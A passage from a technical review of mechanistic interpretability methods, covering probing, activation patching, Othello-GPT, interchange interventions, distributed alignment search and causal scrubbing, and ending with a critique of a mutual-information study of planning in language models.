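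Removal may score low on completeness partly because of the probes used to measure it. These validation probes were trained on natural states, and no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so a probe's high-confidence output on such a state may mean little. Canby and colleagues consider this explanation and attribute the problem to the idea of erasing a property, since "boy" can become "boys" but cannot become a noun without number.

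To check an edit to an internal state, a researcher should train fresh probes for the target property and its likely correlates, run them on the edited states, and report both results beside the change in behaviour. The choice of correlates matters because the probes can reveal unintended changes only in the properties they test. RAVEL, a 2024 benchmark that Canby and colleagues compare with their own framework, evaluates interchange interventions in a broadly similar way, but it requires pairs of inputs that differ only in the target property.

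### Othello-GPT

The best-known case in which probing and intervention agree comes from *Emergent World Representations*, in which Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million random legal games of Othello, written as lists of moves. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and a move turns over the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. The network received no description of the rules or the board. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before.

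Memorization cannot explain the model's low error rate. A model trained without one of the four possible opening moves, and therefore without a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of 0.02% on full games.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong on 1.7% at its best layer, but on about 26% when the network was untrained. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions, a nonlinear probe might compute the board from the list of moves on its own. The high error on the untrained network makes that less likely, because it shows that the same kind of probe could not do so there.

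To test whether the network used the board state that the probe decoded, Li and colleagues adjusted the hidden state at the last move by gradient descent until the probe decoded a board with one disc turned over. They then let the network continue and compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each wrong or missing move as an error. The edit reduced errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game can reach.

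*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the linear probes had failed because their labels were black and white. The same network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black. A disc is black if that bit matches a second bit, whether the player about to move is black. As with the two coin flips, a linear probe cannot read a match from two separate bits. Linear probes for *mine*, *yours* and *empty* reached 99.6% accuracy.

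Editing also became simpler. Adding the probe's vector for *mine* or *yours* at every layer reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and adding the vector for *empty* erased a disc with 0.02 errors. This is steering with a much stricter test than usual, because the output has to match a specific set of legal moves.

Later work has extended both results. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including Mistral and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board, which broadens the evidence about what the states contain. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, repeated the intervention in networks trained on two sets of rules at once. With a probe trained on one game, they could edit the network's internal representation of the other game's board almost as well as with that game's own probe.

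Chawla and colleagues take this as evidence that the network shares one board representation between games. It may also show that the edit can work even when the vector's direction is imprecise. In one pair of games, the two probes' vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.67, where 1 would mean the same direction. The researchers added the vectors at all eight layers, which they acknowledge may over-intervene, and they had not fully optimised the strength. A successful edit like this shows that the network uses the information, but not that it uses exactly the probe's direction.

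Successfully intervening on an internal state does not establish which algorithm the network uses. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, which is that the network updates the board and then works out the legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 on, the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer than the first from which probes can read the whole board correctly. Even so, editing the board still worked in end games, with 0.112 errors. They suggest that the network has more than one way to find legal moves, including simpler ones that do not need the full board when few squares are empty.

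### Other components compensate

Li and colleagues edited several layers because later layers could undo an edit to just one. In one example, they flipped a disc in the state at layer 5, but a probe at layer 6 decoded the original colour. Later layers receive information from earlier positions, which the edit had not changed. When they repeated the edit at the following layers, the change persisted. A single edit that fades after one layer is therefore poor evidence that the state is unused.

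In language models, later layers can also take over work they did not do before. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model as it recalled facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The *direct effect* is how much the layer's output itself adds to the logit of the model's answer. The *total effect* is how much that logit falls when the layer is ablated, including the effect of any resulting changes in later layers.

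They expected ablating a layer to lower the answer's logit by at least the layer's direct effect, because ablation might also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts, the drop was smaller. In their examples, ablating one attention layer made a particular later attention layer contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Some late MLP layers that had been lowering the answer's logit also lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, so it had not been trained to cope with missing parts.

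Later layers can hide a component's contribution by compensating when it is ablated. Suppose an attention layer adds 3 to the answer's logit, a later attention layer adds 1, and a later MLP subtracts 1, for a total of 3. When the first layer is ablated, the second adds 2.5 and the MLP subtracts 0.5, for a total of 2. The ablation lowers the logit by only 1, although the first layer contributed 3.

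When later layers compensate for an ablation, its total effect is much smaller than its direct effect. To confirm that this is the cause, a researcher can record what every later layer contributes before and after the ablation, or hold the later layers at their original values, in which case the ablation in the invented example has its full effect of 3. Ablating the suspected backup together with the original component tests whether the backup replaces the original. McGrath and colleagues replaced each ablated output with its values on 15 other prompts and averaged the results, because a single replacement gave noisy results.

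The right measure of the layer's importance depends on the question. The total effect shows whether the model would still recall the fact without the layer, which matters to someone who wants to delete the fact. The direct effect shows what the layer adds in the intact model, so it is more relevant to a claim about the normal mechanism.

### States the network never produces

Patching only part of a state can create a combination that no input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural states of one class fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. A researcher takes the first coordinate from a state at (1, 0) and the second from a state at (0, 1). The result, (1, 1), is about 1.41 from the centre, so it lies outside the disc even though both original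 states came from the same class.

Researchers have found that three common methods of intervention can produce internal states unlike those that natural inputs produce: adding the difference between two average states, replacing a state with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, and patching a learned subspace. Other researchers have multiplied features by as much as 15. For many claims, an unnatural state is harmless if the change doesn't affect the rest of the network, but it may activate parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs.

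In one of their constructed examples, class A has the states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One hidden unit computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

and outputs 0 for all four states. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the unit outputs 0.5. The network now answers A, as a researcher would hope, but only because of a unit that plays no part in recognising real members of A.

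Grant and colleagues propose projecting edited states back among the natural ones. In this example, the projection gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the network no longer answers A. They take this as confirmation that the original effect came from the unnatural state. But the projected state lies halfway between the two A states and is also one the network never produces. So although the projection removes the silent unit's output, it doesn't fairly test the natural mechanism. Swapping in a complete state from class A would be a fair test here.

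An unnatural state can also behave normally in one context but not in another. When Grant and colleagues added a context value to the same network, an edited state that had produced A instead produced a third class once the context value passed 0.75, a level too low to produce that class from natural states. This problem shows up as an intervention that works on the prompts used to develop it but gives strange results on others. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far edited states are from natural ones and repeating the intervention in varied contexts.

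Grant and colleagues also trained subspace patches to stay close to natural states that have the intended property values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, adding a small penalty for distance from such states reduced the departures without making the patches less effective. On synthetic data, the distance between the patched and natural distributions was 0.032 for patches trained only to produce the intended output and 0.007 for patches trained only to match such natural states. Both kinds changed the output as intended more than 99% of the time, but the second kind worked better on classes outside the training set. Grant and colleagues stress that a small departure can still activate a silent pathway, so this training only lowers the risk.

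### Subspace patches that wake a dormant path

A patch can score perfectly on a state that has no influence in normal use. Makelov and colleagues showed how this happens when researchers patch a single direction v instead of the whole state. Write h_A and h_B for the states on two prompts, and p_A and p_B for their projections onto v. Patching from A into B gives

h_patched = h_B + (p_A − p_B) v

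In an invented network, the input x is 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B. An internal state holds two numbers. The first is a copy of x that no later layer reads. Later layers do read the second, but it is always 0. The output is twice the second number plus x, which arrives by another route, so the output is 1 on A and −1 on B.

Now we patch along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The projections are 0.707 for A and −0.707 for B, so the patch adds 1.414 × v = (1, 1) to B's state, changing it from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output becomes −1 + 2 = 1, the same as on A, so the normalised effect is 1. If we instead replace B's whole state with A's, (1, 0), the output stays at −1 and the effect is 0.

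The diagonal combines a *disconnected* direction, which differs between the prompts but doesn't affect the output, with a *dormant* one, which affects the output but never varies. The difference along the disconnected direction determines how far the patch moves the state, and the output changes because part of that movement is along the dormant direction. Grant and colleagues point out that moving the state along a direction that never varies always creates an unnatural state.

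Makelov and colleagues found this in a language model working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. A gradient-based search found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode a name's position, although earlier work had found the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction in the main hidden state that passed further tests of its role. The same arithmetic may explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing weights in layers that do not seem to store it.

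If patching a direction has a larger effect than patching the full activation, the result is suspicious. Researchers can then split the direction into the component that later weights map to zero and the remainder, and patch each separately. In the invented network, patching either one alone has no effect.

That network can also be described as one in which the sum and the difference of the two numbers both carry x and both affect the output, but their effects always cancel. On this description, the patch acted on a real pathway and disrupted the cancellation. Both descriptions fit the arithmetic, but Makelov and colleagues reject the second as a general explanation because it would require perfectly cancelling pairs in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components.

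In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, and that the cases found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their subspaces. Neither objection removes the need to compare the patched part with the whole. This comparison matters most when the direction was found by optimisation, as it often is in interchange interventions that test a stated algorithm, because a search for any direction that changes the output will find a dormant path as readily as a natural one.

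## Testing a complete account of the algorithm

Changing the second unit of the addition network changes its output, but this doesn't show whether the network adds i and j first, j and k first, or all three digits at once. To distinguish such methods, a researcher has to name their intermediate quantities, say where the network holds them, and change them one at a time.

### Causal abstraction

A claim of *causal abstraction* starts with a high-level algorithm, written as a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from earlier ones. A map assigns each variable its own part of the network and translates the states of that part into values of the variable. The map may leave some parts of the network unassigned. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if every intervention on its variables has the same result as the matching intervention on the network.

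Agreement on ordinary inputs is not enough to show that an account of the algorithm is complete. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) simplify a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. Its three hidden units hold max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁) and x₁ + x₂, and the output is half their sum. They drop the third unit, merge the first two into one variable, and reduce that variable to a yes-or-no value for whether x₁ is at least x₂. The resulting algorithm outputs x₁ if the value is yes and x₂ if it is no.

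The algorithm gives the right output on every input. But suppose we run the network on (3, 1) and set its first two units to 0 and 4, the values they have on (2, 6). The third unit still holds 4, and the network outputs 4. If we make the corresponding change to the algorithm, so that it treats the second number as larger, it outputs the second number of (3, 1), which is 1. *Causal Abstraction* presents the algorithm as an abstraction of the network, but their outputs differ here because the network uses the size of the difference between the two numbers and the algorithm uses only its sign.

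### Interchange intervention accuracy

An *interchange intervention* patches one part of the network and makes the matching change in the algorithm, so that the researcher can compare the two outputs. The base is the input that the network is processing, and the source is the input that supplies the new value. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the proportion of agreements:

IIA = average over pairs (b, s) of 1[ N(b, L ← L(s)) = A(b, V ← V(s)) ]

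N is the network, A is the algorithm, V is the variable, and L is the part of the network assigned to V. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the hypothesis is that the addition network computes S = i + j, stores S in the first unit, and then adds k. Let the base be (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6). The algorithm takes S = 9 from the source and k = 3 from the base, so it outputs 12. The network outputs 6, because its output does not depend on the first unit.

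If the digits are uniform and the base and source are independent, the inert unit still scores 6.7%. The base and source have the same S in 670 of the 10,000 combinations of two digit pairs, and in those cases the algorithm also predicts no change. A second network, with output weights of 1, 0 and 1 in place of 0, 1 and 0, does route S through the first unit.

| Part swapped | Output in the example | IIA, all pairs | IIA, pairs with different S |
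|---|---|---|---|
| First unit, original network | 6 | 6.7% | 0% |
| Second unit, original network | 15 | 10% | 10% |
| First unit, rerouted network | 12 | 100% | 100% |

A probe recovers S perfectly from the first unit of either network. The second unit does affect the output, but it passes on the source's k along with the source's S, so the output matches the prediction only when the two inputs have the same k.

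The last column is the better measure because a swap that should change nothing is an easy test. In the extreme case, where base and source are the same input, IIA is ordinary accuracy. A high score over all pairs can therefore come from inputs on which the variable rarely changes. The 100% also covers only S. In the complete account, the third unit holds k, so the researcher must also swap that unit, both alone and together with the first.

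Geiger and colleagues ran such tests on a BERT model they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences combined words such as *every*, *some* and *no* in ways that make the answer hard to guess. BERT was right on 88% of test examples, compared with 46% for a recurrent network. The proposed algorithm compares matching phrases in the two sentences, from single words up to the whole sentence. For each variable and each candidate location, the researchers ran all one million swaps among 1,000 examples, then looked for the largest subset of examples in which every swap gave the predicted answer. For almost every variable, these subsets were much larger in BERT than in the recurrent network.

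Probes detected the relation between the two object phrases at nearly every location, even after subtracting their accuracy on a control task. Swaps succeeded at only a few locations, most often in the fourth layer, above the first sentence's object adjective.

Reporting a subset shows where the account holds, which an average does not. But even a large subset can be an easy test. In the original addition network, 100 of the 1,000 possible inputs have i + j = 9, and the inert unit passes every test on them because every swap replaces 9 with 9. Geiger and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring at least one swap in the subset that should change the answer, but this is a weak requirement for a subset of hundreds of inputs.

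### Learning where a variable is

Networks often spread a variable over many units, and trying every combination of units is impractical. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns the location instead. It multiplies the hidden state h by an orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates (or reflects) the coordinate axes without stretching anything, and assigns some of the new coordinates to the variable. The swap then takes those coordinates from the source and leaves the rest as they were on the base:

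h_new = h_b + QᵀDQ(h_s − h_b)

D is a diagonal matrix with 1 for each assigned coordinate and 0 for the others. Gradient descent adjusts Q so that the network's output after a swap matches the algorithm's, while the network's weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures IIA on pairs not used to fit Q. With one assigned coordinate, the swap is the single-direction patch that can activate a dormant path.

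The researcher also has to decide how many coordinates the variable needs. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the training with different numbers of coordinates and keeps the best result. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the number along with the rotation, which makes the search practical for Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

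*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced DAS, reports perfect alignments in two experiments. In one, the variable was whether two objects are equal, and in the other, whether one word's meaning entails another's, as *dog* entails *animal*. But the part of the network's representation that held the entailment relation broke down further into parts that held the identities of the words, while the part that held equality did not.

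A perfect score can't distinguish these cases by itself. Suppose a location in an addition network holds i and j as separate numbers, and later layers add them. Swapping the whole location has exactly the effect that the S hypothesis predicts, so IIA is 100% even though the network has not yet added i and j. The researcher has to swap i alone. If that works, the location holds i and j separately, and the addition happens later.

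### Resampling what the hypothesis calls irrelevant

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a method of the same name that changes both the activations that are important under a hypothesis, as interchange interventions do, and all the others. A hypothesis about a network implies that some differences between inputs don't matter at certain places in the network. The researcher replaces each activation with its value on another input, chosen at random from those that are equivalent at that place under the hypothesis, and checks whether the network still behaves as before.

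To scrub the original addition network under the S hypothesis, we take the first unit from a random input with the same i + j, the third unit from one with the same k, and the second unit, which is supposedly irrelevant, from any input. The output is then the sum of three unrelated digits and is correct only 5.5% of the time, so the hypothesis fails. The rerouted network passes with 100% because its output doesn't depend on the second unit.

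Redwood Research used the method to refine its account of induction in a small language model. Induction here means continuing a repeated pattern, so a model that has seen *A B* predicts *B* when it sees *A* again. Redwood also applied the method to a small model that checks whether parentheses balance. A common score for such tests is the share of the model's performance that remains after the resampling.

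A vague hypothesis passes more easily. Suppose the hypothesis is only that the first unit of the rerouted network depends on i and j in some way. The replacement must then come from an input with the same i and j. Such inputs also have the same S, so this weaker hypothesis passes whenever the S hypothesis does. At the extreme, a hypothesis that treats no two inputs as equivalent leaves every activation unchanged and scores 100%. A score therefore means little unless the researcher also reports how much resampling the hypothesis allowed.

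### A flexible map can supply the algorithm

DAS uses a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. Any invertible map between hidden states and new coordinates qualifies. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a restriction on the map, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, under these conditions:

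- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs give different states at every layer.
- At every layer, some state would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions whose values come from actual inputs, which are the ones researchers use in practice.

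The original addition network shows how a map can do this. Call its units u₁ = i + j, u₂ = i + j + k and u₃ = k, where the output depends on u₂ alone. Define new coordinates

z₁ = u₂ − u₃, z₂ = u₃, z₃ = u₁

and assign S to z₁. For the base (1, 2, 3), z₁ is 3 and z₂ is 3. For the source (4, 5, 6), z₁ is 9. After the swap, converting back gives u₂ = z₁ + z₂ = 9 + 3 = 12, so the network outputs 12, as the hypothesis predicts. The same holds for every pair of inputs, so IIA is 100% in a network that never uses i + j as an intermediate quantity. The map subtracts k from the total, lets us replace the remainder, and adds k back, with the help of a unit that the network itself ignores.

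This map is linear but stretches the space, and no rotation of the three units can do the same for all pairs. A rotation can if we multiply the values in the two idle units by 10, which has no effect on the output. Swapping along the direction (0.001, 0.995, −0.0995) then gives the predicted output every time. Splitting the direction, as for a suspected dormant path, exposes the problem, because the part along the second unit scores 10% on its own and the part along the idle units scores 6.7%. Restricting the map to rotations helps, but the restriction can fail when the activity that the network ignores is large enough.

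Sutter and colleagues also tested whether gradient descent finds such maps in practice. They trained a small network to take two pairs of vectors and decide whether the vectors are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the answers. With rotations, IIA for this algorithm fell sharply in the third layer. With a flexible nonlinear map, it was close to perfect in every layer, so where the network appeared to hold the two comparisons depended on the choice of map. The most flexible map scored over 80% even when the network had random weights.

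They then tested the Pythia language models on prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is *Juana*. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. But nonlinear maps reached near-perfect IIA in randomly initialised models of every size, down to 31 million parameters, even though random models can't solve the task. The theorem doesn't cover these results, because it assumes that the model can solve the task.

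For one algorithm, however, which copies the first vector and works out the rest in one step, IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map, even though a perfect map exists by the theorem. Further experiments suggested that the nonlinear map was too small. A search can therefore fail even when a perfect map exists, and the failure may show only that the map used was too weak.

An unrestricted alignment map has the same weakness as an unrestricted probe, since it can compute the value of any variable from a state that identifies the input. An alignment map also writes the altered state back, so it can write one that produces the desired output. Intervening on the network doesn't remove the problem, because the trained map determines the intervention. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers never settled how flexible a probe should be, and that the same question now applies to alignment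 maps.

### Several explanations can pass the same tests

Even with no learned map, the tests may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, using two hidden layers of three units each so that it was small enough to search exhaustively. XOR can be written as many formulas, including *(a or b) and not (a and b)* and *(a and not b) or (b and not a)*. These formulas have different intermediate values, so at most one should describe what a given unit computes.

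They first looked for circuits, meaning subsets of units and connections that compute XOR when everything else is removed, and found 85 that made no errors. For each circuit, they listed every way of reading its units as logic gates that was consistent with the units' activations. This gave 45,543 readings, an average of 535.8 per circuit. They then started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that could hold the algorithms' variables. They found 159 placements with an IIA of 1, including some for each algorithm.

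The problem was worse in wider networks. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute more logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

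Some of these competing explanations matter more than others. Two circuits that differ only by a superfluous connection can be equally accurate and still count as separate explanations. A circuit that works alone may play little part in the full network, where other units contribute to the output. The 159 placements are harder to dismiss, because each one passed intervention tests on the intact network and together they support two different algorithms.

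XOR also has only four distinct inputs, apart from small amounts of noise, which leaves little behaviour to constrain an explanation. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to large language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

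### What researchers can do about it

One reply is to restrict the map. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when researchers have reason to believe the network stores the variable linearly. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer nonlinear map scored almost perfectly throughout training, while the score for linear maps rose roughly as the model learned the task. This seems to favour linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formalise this intuition. The linear maps' scores also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so these maps may have learned part of the task too.

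Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network gives a baseline, as it does for probes. If the map scores nearly as well on the untrained copy, most of its success comes from the search.

Another reply is to test on new inputs. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists for known inputs, but not that it can be learned from a sample. In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, the maps generalised to unseen prompts when the names were familiar, but IIA was low when the test prompts used different names from the training prompts. A random split into training and test data would have missed this, so the test set should differ from the training set in content that the proposed algorithm treats as irrelevant.

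The third reply is to accept a class of explanations. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to control a behaviour may accept any explanation that predicts the effects of the planned edits. A researcher can then report what all the surviving explanations share, for example that a decision depends on whether two inputs match, and leave the order of the steps open.

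This is reasonable as long as the claim is equally modest. Two algorithms that agree on every tested intervention may disagree on an untested one, and an auditor needs to know which is right to predict how a model will behave in new situations. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't identify the right one, because simplicity did not single one out in these experiments.

### Stating the assumptions

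A high IIA therefore supports a claim about the algorithm only under certain assumptions about the map, the inputs and the rest of the network. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked how often papers state such assumptions. They first examined ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction, activation patching and probing. None had a section devoted to the assumptions behind its causal claims, although six discussed some of them. Five did not distinguish a good score on a validation measure from support for a causal claim, and three did so only partly. The two that fully distinguished them, by Makelov and colleagues and by Canby and colleagues, were both about how such methods fail.

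One person coded the ten papers, which Lin and Liu had chosen deliberately, so the counts don't estimate how common the practice is. They then had two people independently code 30 papers, and neither coder found a dedicated section in these either. Of the 30 papers, 19 substituted a score for assumptions if disagreements were resolved in the paper's favour, and 26 did if they were resolved against it.

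The coders of the 30 papers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. An abstract can hardly contain a section on assumptions, so finding 0 out of 30 adds almost nothing to the finding of 0 out of 10. The coders also agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26 for this question and 0.43 for the question about substitution. Lin and Liu acknowledge the restriction to abstracts and describe the substitution count as a moderate-confidence pattern. They attribute the poor agreement to papers disclosing assumptions unclearly, but an unclear coding scheme would have the same effect.

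The audit is weak evidence about the field, but Lin and Liu's request doesn't depend on its counts. They ask authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and, if so, what strategy identifies the cause. They want the main text to list the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons to believe each one. They also ask authors to test each core assumption, show how the conclusion changes if it is false, or say what finding would count against it. Finally, they ask authors to discuss what remains of the conclusion if the assumptions fail.

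Lin and Liu concede that such sections could become boilerplate, and exempt papers that make no causal claims. To make the disclosure for a DAS result specific and useful, researchers could state that their claim assumes a linear encoding, that the search on an untrained network scored no better than chance, and that a drop in IIA on prompts with unfamiliar names would count against the proposed algorithm.

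## Judging a planning claim that rests on mutual information

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues looked for planning by measuring how much information a model's hidden states on a prompt share with its hidden states several tokens later. They concluded, without intervening on any hidden state, that language models plan internally to an extent that depends on the task. Models that store no plan would also produce the same measurements.

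### From hidden states to codes

The experiments used 12-layer transformers trained on two artificial tasks. One version of each model learned to predict the next token, and another learned to predict several upcoming tokens at once through extra output heads. After training, the model was given a prompt, and an encoder compressed its states at every position in every layer except the last, taken together, into one of 256 codes. A second encoder compressed the final-layer state at each later position, which determines the model's next-token probabilities, into one of 64 codes.

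Each curve shows the mutual information between the two codes, estimated from counts and divided by its highest value at any later position. Every curve therefore peaks at 1, whether that highest value is 5 bits or 0.05 bits.

The table shows how closely the decoders could rebuild the states. The errors are fractions of the length of the original vector, so a decoder that always output zeros would score 1:

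| Task | Numbers in the prompt's states, on average | Error, prompt's states | Error, later states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 135,168 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Short paths | 591,360 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Long paths | 165,888 | 0.59 | 0.49 |

(For long paths, they kept only every third layer and left out the commas.) A decoder that gave every prompt the same average state would probably also score below 1, so these errors don't show how much of the difference between prompts survives.

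They validated the method on variables with known mutual information. A took one of 1,024 equally likely values, and B equalled A with a chosen probability and otherwise took one of the other values at random. At a probability of 0.5, A and B share 4 bits. Each value of A stood for a block of hidden states, and each value of B for a final-layer state. Estimates from the codes put the different probabilities in the correct order and came closer to the true curve as the number of codes grew, even when each value stood for 16 unrelated states.

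This is good evidence that the codes can rank how strongly variables depend on each other when the variables' own distributions stay the same. But the planning experiments compare different targets, such as the states one and ten tokens ahead. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues argue that any change in the values must come from the relation between the variables, because they compare values only within one set-up, with every component held fixed.

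A difference in mutual information between positions could also come from the target's entropy. Suppose the prompt's code fully determines the later code at two positions, with 16 equally likely later codes at the first and 4 at the second. The mutual information is 4 bits at the first position and 2 bits at the second, although the dependence is complete at both. Dividing both values by the larger one, 4 bits, gives 1 and 0.5, while dividing each by its own target's entropy gives 1 for both.

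### Results on grammar and path-finding

In the first task, the model continued sentences of 16 to 67 tokens generated by an artificial grammar. The normalised mutual information was highest for the state that produces the next token and fell to about a fifth of that value for the state ten tokens later. A model with more than twice as many parameters showed the same decline. Training on several tokens at once slowed the decline only slightly.

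Some of this dependence may come from position. Prompt lengths were chosen at random from 8 to 24 tokens, which is 4.1 bits of variation. If the prompt's code reflects its length and the later code reflects how far the sentence has got, the two will share information even if neither contains any information about the words. Measuring the dependence separately for each prompt length would remove this effect. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also trained probes on the same prompt states, and these predicted only the immediate next token clearly better than chance. They attribute this to the limits of probes on such large inputs, but we would also expect it if the dependence further ahead were mostly about position.

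In the second task, the prompt lists the edges of a graph in random order, as pairs of node labels, and the model must write a path from node 1 to node 2. Each graph contains two correct paths, plus decoys of the same length that start at node 1 but end elsewhere. Short paths have two nodes between the endpoints and long paths have four. Here the dependence stayed high along the whole path. On short paths, it was higher for the second intermediate node than for the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare this pattern to a person working backwards from the goal.

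The prompts suggest a simpler explanation. The graph generator never attaches side branches to node 2, so only the two correct paths touch it. Any label beside a 2 in the edge list is therefore a correct second node, and a model can find it with a single attention step. Finding the first node is harder because node 1 has at least four neighbours, of which at most two lie on a correct path.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also asked whether a model that has solved a graph keeps information about the correct path it didn't choose. They divided the information that the prompt's code has about this alternative path by the information it has about a decoy:

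| Paths and training | Alternative ÷ decoy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Short, next token | 7.60 ± 0.78 | 92% |
| Short, several tokens | 6.29 ± 0.17 | 88% |
| Long, next token | 1.45 ± 0.01 | 60% |
| Long, several tokens | 1.82 ± 0.27 | 85% |

They describe ratios above 1 as "branch awareness".

### The prompt already contains both paths

The edge list determines both the alternative path and the decoy. If the full states identify the prompt, as they usually do, they contain complete information about both paths, so the true mutual information ratio is the ratio of the two paths' entropies.

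Correct and decoy paths have equal entropy over the nodes between their endpoints. The generator gives these nodes random labels from 3 to 28, so a short path of either kind has 26 × 25 = 650 equally likely pairs of intermediate nodes, or 9.3 bits. But a correct path always ends at node 2, while a decoy ends at a random label. If the "entire path" that the encoder compresses includes the last node, a decoy has 15,600 possible values, or 13.9 bits. Reporting the entropy of both sets of codes would show whether they differ. The problem doesn't arise for long paths, where Ustaomeroglu and colleagues averaged the information over the intermediate nodes, each of which has 4.7 bits of entropy.

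With equal entropies the true ratio is 1, so a measured ratio of 7.60 comes entirely from what the compression keeps. The encoder uses its 8 bits for whatever best reconstructs the states, so the result means that nodes on a route to the goal account for more of the variation in the states than nodes on a dead end. This probably reflects something the model learned, but a model that searches backwards from node 2 will find both correct paths even if it never compares them.

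The label beside node 2 may also explain much of the ratio. It belongs to a correct path in every prompt and is easy to find because it is next to the fixed label 2. It is one of two intermediate nodes on short paths and one of four on long paths, which would help explain why the ratio is so much smaller for long paths. Recalculating the ratio without this node would test the idea. Running the procedure on an untrained model would show how much of the ratio comes from the layout of the prompt.

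The paths share no nodes, which makes them slightly dependent rather than uncorrelated, as Ustaomeroglu and colleagues argue they are. Someone who knows the two intermediate nodes of the chosen path can rule them out for any other path. This leaves 24 × 23 = 552 pairs and provides 0.24 bits of information. The effect is the same for the alternative and the decoy, so it pulls the ratio towards 1 and doesn't weaken their result.

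The high dependence along the path has a similar weakness. A model that stores no plan and works through the graph again before writing each node would also show high dependence. Its later states and the prompt's code both depend on the graph, so they share information at every step, with the prompt as their common cause. Any model that solves the task accurately will show this pattern, because the graph restricts every node of the answer to a few possibilities. An artificial sentence restricts its later words much less, so the dependence fades. The contrast between the tasks may therefore reflect how far each prompt fixes its continuation rather than how far the model plans. The natural baseline is the mutual information between the prompt's text and the later tokens, measured with codes of the same size.

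### Two formulas in the appendix

A third experiment tested which earlier states are informative about the next token in ordinary web text. An earlier version of the paper, *Language Model Planning from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, presented this as one of three aspects of planning, but the current version treats it as a separate use of the method. The codes of recent positions were the most informative. To check whether the last position alone explained this, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues estimated a conditional mutual information.

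Call the states at the last position B, the states at the fifteen positions before it A, and the final-layer state that determines the next token C. They want I(A; C | B), which is what the earlier positions add once the last one is known. The chain rule gives

I(A; C | B) = I(A, B; C) − I(B; C)

but the appendix subtracts I(A; C) instead. The result is I(B; C | A), which is what the last position adds to the earlier ones.

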